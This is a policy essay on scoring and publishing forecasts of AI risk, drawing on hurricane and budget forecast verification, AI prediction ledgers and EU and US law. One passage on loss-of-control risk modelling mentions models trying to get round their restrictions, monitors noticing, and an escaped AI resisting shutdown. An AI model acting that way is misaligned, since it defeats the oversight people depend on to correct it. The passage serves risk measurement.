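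Reciprocal scoring has passed one relevant test. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' forecasts and others to predict events whose outcomes could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. So people who try to predict each other's forecasts can end up close to the truth, at least when careful work on the available evidence leads towards it.

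That condition is doubtful for AI extinction. If the true risk is 0.01% and every thoughtful person wrongly believes it is 1%, both teams will say 1% and get perfect scores. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from 2022 are now public, so future forecasters can start from those figures and adjust them slightly. Estimates would then converge because everyone had read the same report.

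In the 2022 tournament, which used a form of the method, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is at most mild evidence for the lower figures. Better judges may see less danger, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own estimate was near the typical one would have predicted the others' estimates well without special insight.

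Some scholars want a score that penalizes underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, because underestimating is so much worse. Karger and his co-authors reject this. They argue that if ministers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should teach them about small probabilities and not distort the forecasts. They would use the log score, give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%, and check answers for consistency. For example, a forecaster who gives war a lower probability over the next three years than over the first of those years has made a mistake that can be found immediately. These checks take little effort, but a consistent set of estimates can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

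### Risk models built from steps

Engineers estimate the probability of a disaster they have never seen by breaking it into smaller events they have seen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large example. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts assign a probability to each branch and then combine the probabilities.

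Reactor operation since the study provides a rough test of its estimate. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the world's power reactors have since run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That implies about one such accident, but cores have melted at three sites, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right, three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time, and Chernobyl's design was not among those the study covered. The estimate was therefore perhaps somewhat low, but not absurd. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, which is a common way for such models to fail.

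A model of AI-assisted biological attack might use the following invented numbers. Ten groups a year make a serious attempt, 20% of them get past a developer's safeguards, 10% of those obtain the materials, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, and 10% of those cause mass deaths. Multiplying these figures gives 0.001 attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. If each of the five figures could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way, from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 85 a year. If all five errors run in the same direction, the factor is 243.

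Measuring one step exactly would only reduce the factor from 12 to 9, but several of these steps can be measured. Trials with novices can estimate success in the laboratory, and records of blocked attempts can test the assumed number of attackers. Scorers can therefore check parts of the model without waiting for an attack.

Jackson and colleagues explain why the engineers' methods fit AI poorly. The classical version assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose models operate in open-ended settings and can make errors that look plausible. Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of one step depends on the others, can handle shared causes, but they need many more estimates, and experts find it hard to make good ones. One adaptation for AI gives bands of risk instead of single probabilities and records the assumptions behind them. The European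 Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

Stepwise models are most promising for misuse, where the attacker's path is fairly well understood. For extinction through loss of control, researchers can measure some early steps, such as how often a model tries to get round its restrictions and how often monitors notice. They have no data on later steps, such as whether an escaped AI could resist shutdown or kill everyone. Two analysts who have carefully measured the earlier steps and agree on them will still reach final estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand if one puts 10% on the last step and the other puts 0.01%.

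## What publishing a track record involves

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, but governments and AI developers also make judgements about the next year or two. If they published a *track record*, meaning a complete list of their past forecasts with outcomes and scores, outsiders could see how good those judgements are. Weather and budget forecasters already publish something close to this, and governments and AI developers could copy much of what they do.

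### What the record has to contain

The forecaster has to list every forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Someone who compiles the list afterwards will tend to choose forecasts that fit their opinion of the forecaster, perhaps without meaning to. Each entry also needs fixed wording and a deadline that can mean only one date, unlike "by 2025" in the British assessments. Someone other than the forecaster, like Barnes's outside experts in Canada, should then judge whether the forecast came true, using rules written before the forecast's period begins.

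Good forecasters revise their estimates, so the record should add each revision with its date and keep the old figure. Suppose a developer gives an event a 20% chance for 99 days, raises it to 95% on the hundredth day, and the event happens that evening. Scoring only the last figure gives an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025. Averaging over the hundred days gives 0.63, which better reflects how little warning anyone received. Developers' safety policies need dated revisions too. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its policy for a good reason or weakened it.

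A score means little without a simple *baseline*, such as a rule that predicts no change. A forecaster's *skill* is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The eight British judgements had a skill of 60% under the first coding, measured against a baseline of always saying 50%. A rule that extends current trends would be harder to beat, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat such a rule.

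The record also has to state how many forecasts the forecaster dropped and how many remain unresolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that developers have an incentive not to report a high score on a hacking test, because it brings them more scrutiny. If they don't report the score, forecasts about it can't be resolved.

### How omissions flatter a forecaster

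Suppose an agency gives an 80% probability to each of 20 events and 12 of them happen. It was overconfident, and its Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. If it leaves out five of the eight events that didn't happen because the outcomes were "unclear", its published record will show 12 of 15 events happening, which is exactly 80%, and it will look perfectly calibrated.

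| Forecasts included | Number | Share that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 60% | 0.28 |
| All except five failures | 15 | 80% | 0.16 |

The shorter list gives a score of 0.16 and makes the agency look perfectly calibrated. Readers who don't know that the agency dropped five forecasts of 80% have no reason to doubt that score. If the agency discloses the omission, readers can work out that the full score must lie between 0.13, if all five events happened, and 0.28, if none did.

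Vague forecasts can distort a score as much as omitted ones. Suppose a developer makes ten precise forecasts and ten vague ones, all at 70%. Five of the precise events happen, and a friendly judge counts all ten vague ones as having happened. Overall, 75% of the forecast events are counted as having happened, close to the stated 70%, and the Brier score is 0.19. On the precise forecasts alone, the score is worse, at 0.29.

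### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After each season, its staff reconstruct the storms' paths and compare them with the forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the centre's 48-hour Atlantic position forecasts in 2025 were off by 53.4 nautical miles (about 99 kilometres) on average, slightly above the official target of 52. The forecasts are also compared with a baseline model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no data on the state of the atmosphere. The baseline's average error was 190.6 nautical miles, so the forecasters' skill, the percentage by which their error was smaller than the baseline's, was 72%.

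The average 48-hour error in the wind-speed forecasts was 13.7 knots, against a target of 10 and an average of 10.0 over the previous five years. The baseline model's error also rose, by 40%, because an unusually large share of the forecasts concerned storms that strengthened very quickly. Measured against that baseline, the forecasters' skill rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Without the baseline, the larger error would have looked like a decline in skill. An AI agency with a bad year could use the same comparison to find out whether its judgement had slipped or its questions had become harder.

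The centre also has fixed rules about which forecasts count. The storm must have been a tropical cyclone both when forecasters issued the forecast and at the time the forecast was for. If they issue a special forecast between the regular ones, the original forecast still counts. In 2025 they issued 240 Atlantic forecasts and could check 148 of them at 48 hours and 64 at five days. The report gives these numbers beside the errors.

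The closest parallel to AI risk estimates is the centre's forecasts of whether an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. Forecasters choose a probability in steps of ten percentage points, once for the next two days and once for the next seven. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%. The 664 forecasts are far from independent, because forecasters update the forecast for each disturbance every six hours.

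The National Hurricane Center does not have an independent judge; its own staff reconstruct the storms' paths and write the report. But it publishes a file of individual Atlantic forecast errors going back to 1970, so anyone can recalculate the averages. It also publishes unflattering comparisons. On the same set of 48-hour forecasts, a Google DeepMind model missed by 41.4 nautical miles and the centre by 49.2.

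Hurricane forecasters also use their past errors in new forecasts. They draw the cone on a hurricane map from circles sized to contain two-thirds of their position errors from the previous five years. An AI developer could similarly give each forecast a range based on the errors in its earlier forecasts.

### Budget forecasts

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, compares its projections of revenue, spending and the deficit with the actual figures every year. CBO (2026) reported that its June 2024 projection of revenue for the 2025 fiscal year was $334 billion, or 6%, too low. That error was almost exactly its average since 1983. It overestimated the deficit by 0.7% of GDP, less than its past average error of 1.1%.

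CBO has had to decide how to score a projection when the government later changes the outcome, which is also the main difficulty with AI warnings. By law, its projections assume that Congress will not change existing law, so before scoring them CBO adds the estimated effects of laws passed later. It makes no such adjustment for tariffs a president imposes, and it counts the resulting difference as an error. CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion. CBO therefore published its errors with and without customs duties. Excluding them reduces the revenue error from 6% to 4% and the deficit error from 0.7% to 0.3% of GDP.

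A developer whose forecast assumed that safeguards would not change could publish two scores, one adjusted for new safeguards and one unadjusted. It would have to choose the adjustment method in advance, because otherwise it could adjust only the forecasts that turned out badly.

CBO's budget report measures the agency's accuracy against its own past errors, which cannot show whether another forecaster would have done better. Its separate review of economic forecasts (CBO 2025) compares the agency's record, going back as far as 1976, with those of the administration and two groups of private forecasters.

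A 2011 law requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to publish a similar evaluation every year, and the OBR must explain why its forecasts differed from the results, according to a Treasury ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The June 2026 edition examined forecasts for the 2024–25 financial year. Black (2026), in *How Chancellor Reeves torpedoed the economy*, citing The Times, reports that the OBR underestimated borrowing by more than £60 billion in its forecasts of both March 2023 and March 2024. The OBR partly blamed persistent inflation and interest rates, which raised the cost of debt and welfare.

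The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026) made a questionable choice in its five-year comparison when it replaced the official forecast of March 2020 with a scenario from July of that year. It explained that the March forecast predated any understanding of the pandemic's scale, so the scenario was a more meaningful test. That is true for testing the OBR's economic model, but the OBR could have scored both the forecast and the scenario, because a minister who relies on a five-year forecast also bears the risk of a pandemic. A forecaster who leaves out the years with big surprises will also look better at long-range forecasting than any forecaster really is.

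A track record is much easier to keep for hurricane and budget forecasts than for estimates of AI risk, because their outcomes are known on schedule and measured in standard units. An AI record would have fewer entries and more disputes about what happened, which makes it more important to fix the wording of each forecast and have an outside judge decide the outcome.

### Records of AI forecasts

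The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest public record of this kind. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits are excluded, 57% if each counts as half a hit, and 67% if each counts as a full hit.

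The record meets several of the requirements. It lists every prediction before the outcome, includes the misses and gives a reason for each verdict. It also reports a useful lesson from the misses, which is that the predictions were more often wrong about timing than direction. A 2018 prediction was that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until several years later.

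The authors grade themselves, however, and some of the hits in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) look generous:

| Prediction | Reason given for a hit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A small model will match 90.88% accuracy on an image test with a tenth of the parameters | A model reached 89.53% | Lower accuracy, and only about a fifth as many parameters |
| An AI song will reach the US top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024 | One song "already did this"; another reached number 27 in Germany | The German chart was not in the prediction, and the earlier song came before it |
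| A large AI company will acquire or build a chip company | Companies were raising money or designing their own chips | A note says a later edition had "broadened" the wording |

Counting these three as misses would lower the hit rate to 43%. The last one also conflicts with the authors' rule against editing published predictions, although they deserve credit for leaving the note visible. They also marked a prediction about the November 2026 elections as partial before anyone had voted.

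A larger weakness is that the predictions have no probabilities. The authors argue, fairly, that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of the events were unlikely, but they do not provide a better one. A result of 48% is impressive if well-informed outsiders would have given these events a 25% chance on average, but ordinary if they would have given them 50%. Nine predictions are open for 2027. One is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a leading developer's closed model, which is specific enough to score once it has a probability. Another is simply "AGI 2027," which no judge could settle without first choosing a definition of artificial general intelligence.

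A forecaster can also publish a favourable selection alongside a full record. The State of AI Report's separate page about its best calls links to the complete scorecard, so readers can see more than the successes.

People who keep private ledgers of famous predictions choose which ones to include, often after the outcome is known. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger, which added this prediction in June 2026, marks it as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But its grading rule tests whether AI replaced radiologists, and Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them. He may well have been wrong about that too, but the number of radiologists isn't enough to show whether he was.

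Verdicts without probabilities can also credit people with predictions they did not make. The Ledger's only hit is a bet by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet committed him only to a probability above 16%, against less than 8% for his opponent. He was closer to the truth, but he had not predicted that an AI would win. The Ledger does have a good format, in which each entry gives the claim, the grading rule, archived evidence and a dated history of changes to the verdict.

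Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed using language models to score the reliability of public figures. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI System Reliability Tracking*, the models would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, check each one, and give the person a separate score for each topic. A browser tool could show a warning beside an article by someone with a poor record on its subject. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars.

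The models would collect everything, so the person could not choose which predictions to include, and deleting an old statement would count against them. This is the proposal's best feature. Its treatment of vague claims is less convincing. Forethought would average the score over the plausible interpretations, so whoever lists the interpretations would largely decide the result. It would be simpler to leave vague claims unscored and publish how many there are. Forethought would also reward "interesting" predictions so that people do not make only safe ones, but this gives forecasters a reason to say something bolder than they believe. Measuring skill against a baseline discourages safe predictions without that side effect.

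Private trackers can easily fail. PunditTracker, which began giving commentators letter grades in 2013, never found lasting funding and has closed. Named people who receive low scores could also sue the tracker. Both risks are reasons to make the organisations that issue the estimates responsible for publishing their own track records.

### What the law requires of developers

The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. The code's safety and security chapter calls for an estimate of when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range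 of dates or a probability distribution, and must include reasons and assumptions.

An estimate like that is almost a scorable forecast, but the developer both defines the tiers and judges whether a model has reached one. The public may never see the estimate, since the code calls for publishing summaries of frameworks only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also does not appear to require anyone to compare an old estimate with what happened.

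California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure but less forecasting. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require developers to give probabilities or score earlier assessments.

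SB 53 may also discourage precise commitments. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to act at a measured threshold. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks, which scored between 8% and 34% overall, and found that vague commitments made it difficult to tell whether companies had kept them.

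New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In June 2025, when it was still a bill, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described it and an Illinois bill as both aiming to make developers publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. Such an audit can establish whether a company followed its protocol, but a company that did so perfectly could still be badly wrong about the risk. The New York law, like California's, does not appear to require developers to check past estimates against outcomes.

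These laws could still supply some of the outcomes a record needs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm after a model's release, partly because even well-designed safety policies will miss some problems. A forecast that a developer will have at most two serious incidents in a year is of little use if nobody has to report incidents. To add the missing step, lawmakers could copy the British budget rule, which requires the forecaster to explain each year why its forecasts differed from the results.

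### Secrecy, hedging, easy questions and blame

A government may have good reasons to withhold a forecast, since an attacker could learn from it which defences officials think are weak. It can still prove later what it forecast by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The agency adds random characters to the forecast so that nobody can guess the text, publishes the hash when it makes the forecast, and releases the full text when it is safe. Anyone can then check that the text matches the hash.

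This method works only if the agency publishes how many forecasts it sealed, because otherwise it could seal 100 and reveal only the 60 that came true. It also cannot help if the outcome stays secret, as with the British judgement about how much malware foreign states hold. In such cases, an outside judge with a security clearance could decide which forecasts came true and publish only the totals.

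Forecasters do best under the Brier score by reporting what they believe, so it doesn't reward the hedging that some people worry about. But analysts could avoid being scored by replacing probabilities with words such as "could". Counting unscorable statements would help detect this, and an agency whose share of them doubled after scoring began would need to explain the increase.

Forecasters could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Suppose an agency's ten difficult forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.30, and it adds 90 forecasts of 1% for unlikely events that do not happen. Its mean falls to 0.03. But a baseline that scores 0.25 on the difficult questions and also assigns 1% to the easy ones has a mean of 0.025, so the agency's skill relative to the baseline is still about −20%, as it was before the easy questions were added. Letting outsiders choose some of the questions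 would help too, because comparison with a baseline does not show whether an agency has avoided a subject.

Fear of blame is harder to answer because it is justified. An agency that publishes its mistakes gives critics material they would not otherwise have. A RealClearMarkets column, *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026), used CBO's own report as evidence that its forecasts are "almost always wrong". Sledge (2026), in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*, covered the OBR's evaluation under a headline that called the error a "blunder".

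However, the long record also gives CBO its best defence. No budget forecast will be exactly right, and CBO can show that an error of 6% is normal for revenue. When the House Budget Committee asked about the accuracy of CBO's deficit projections, *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel, 2024) could refer members to a report that the agency already issued every winter. AI developers would find it easier to publish their errors if the law required it, since no company would suffer for being the only one to do so. They would still fear lawsuits, because a company that had put the chance of a serious incident at 10% and released the model anyway could expect that figure to be used against it in court. Lawmakers might have to limit the use of honest estimates as evidence, though that would also protect some companies that had acted recklessly.

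### A vague judgement as a record entry

Official documents often contain sentences like this invented one: "AI is likely to make fraud more common and more convincing in the coming years." It includes the probability word "likely" but no deadline, no measure of "more convincing" and no way to tell whether AI caused any increase. The table shows the sentence rewritten as an entry in a public record. All the figures are illustrative, and the revision shows how an entry would look after its estimate changed.

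| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | Of 1,000 payment-fraud cases drawn at random from those UK banks record in 2027, at least 100 involve a cloned voice or fake video of a real person |
| Counting rules | Attempts count even if the bank stopped the payment; a case with no surviving evidence of a fake counts as "no" |
| Probability and date of issue | 35%, 1 December 2026 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
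| Judge | Three fraud investigators chosen by the national statistics office, deciding by majority before 31 March 2028 |
| Baseline | 20%, the median of an outside panel on the date of issue |
| Revisions | 1 July 2027: raised to 50% after a half-year sample found 80 cases in 1,000 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.42 for the first figure, 0.34 averaged over time; baseline 0.64 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.12 for the first figure, 0.18 averaged over time; baseline 0.04 |
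| If the judges cannot settle it | The entry stays in the list and in the count of unsettled forecasts, with the reason |

The forecaster has to estimate the probability of the new event afresh, because the original "likely", which means 55% to 75% on the British yardstick, described a much broader claim. The new event leaves out fraud that uses AI-written text, because investigators cannot reliably recognise such text, and it sets a threshold that the original did not have. If the agency reused the original probability, it could appear to overstate the risk merely because someone made its wording precise, as may have happened in the American comparison of intelligence reports with a prediction market.

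Because the entry counts attempts, better defences by banks will not make a sound warning look false. But the entry measures how often criminals use AI, not how much they steal with it. A second forecast could cover whether total recorded fraud losses in 2027 will be at least 25% higher than in 2025.
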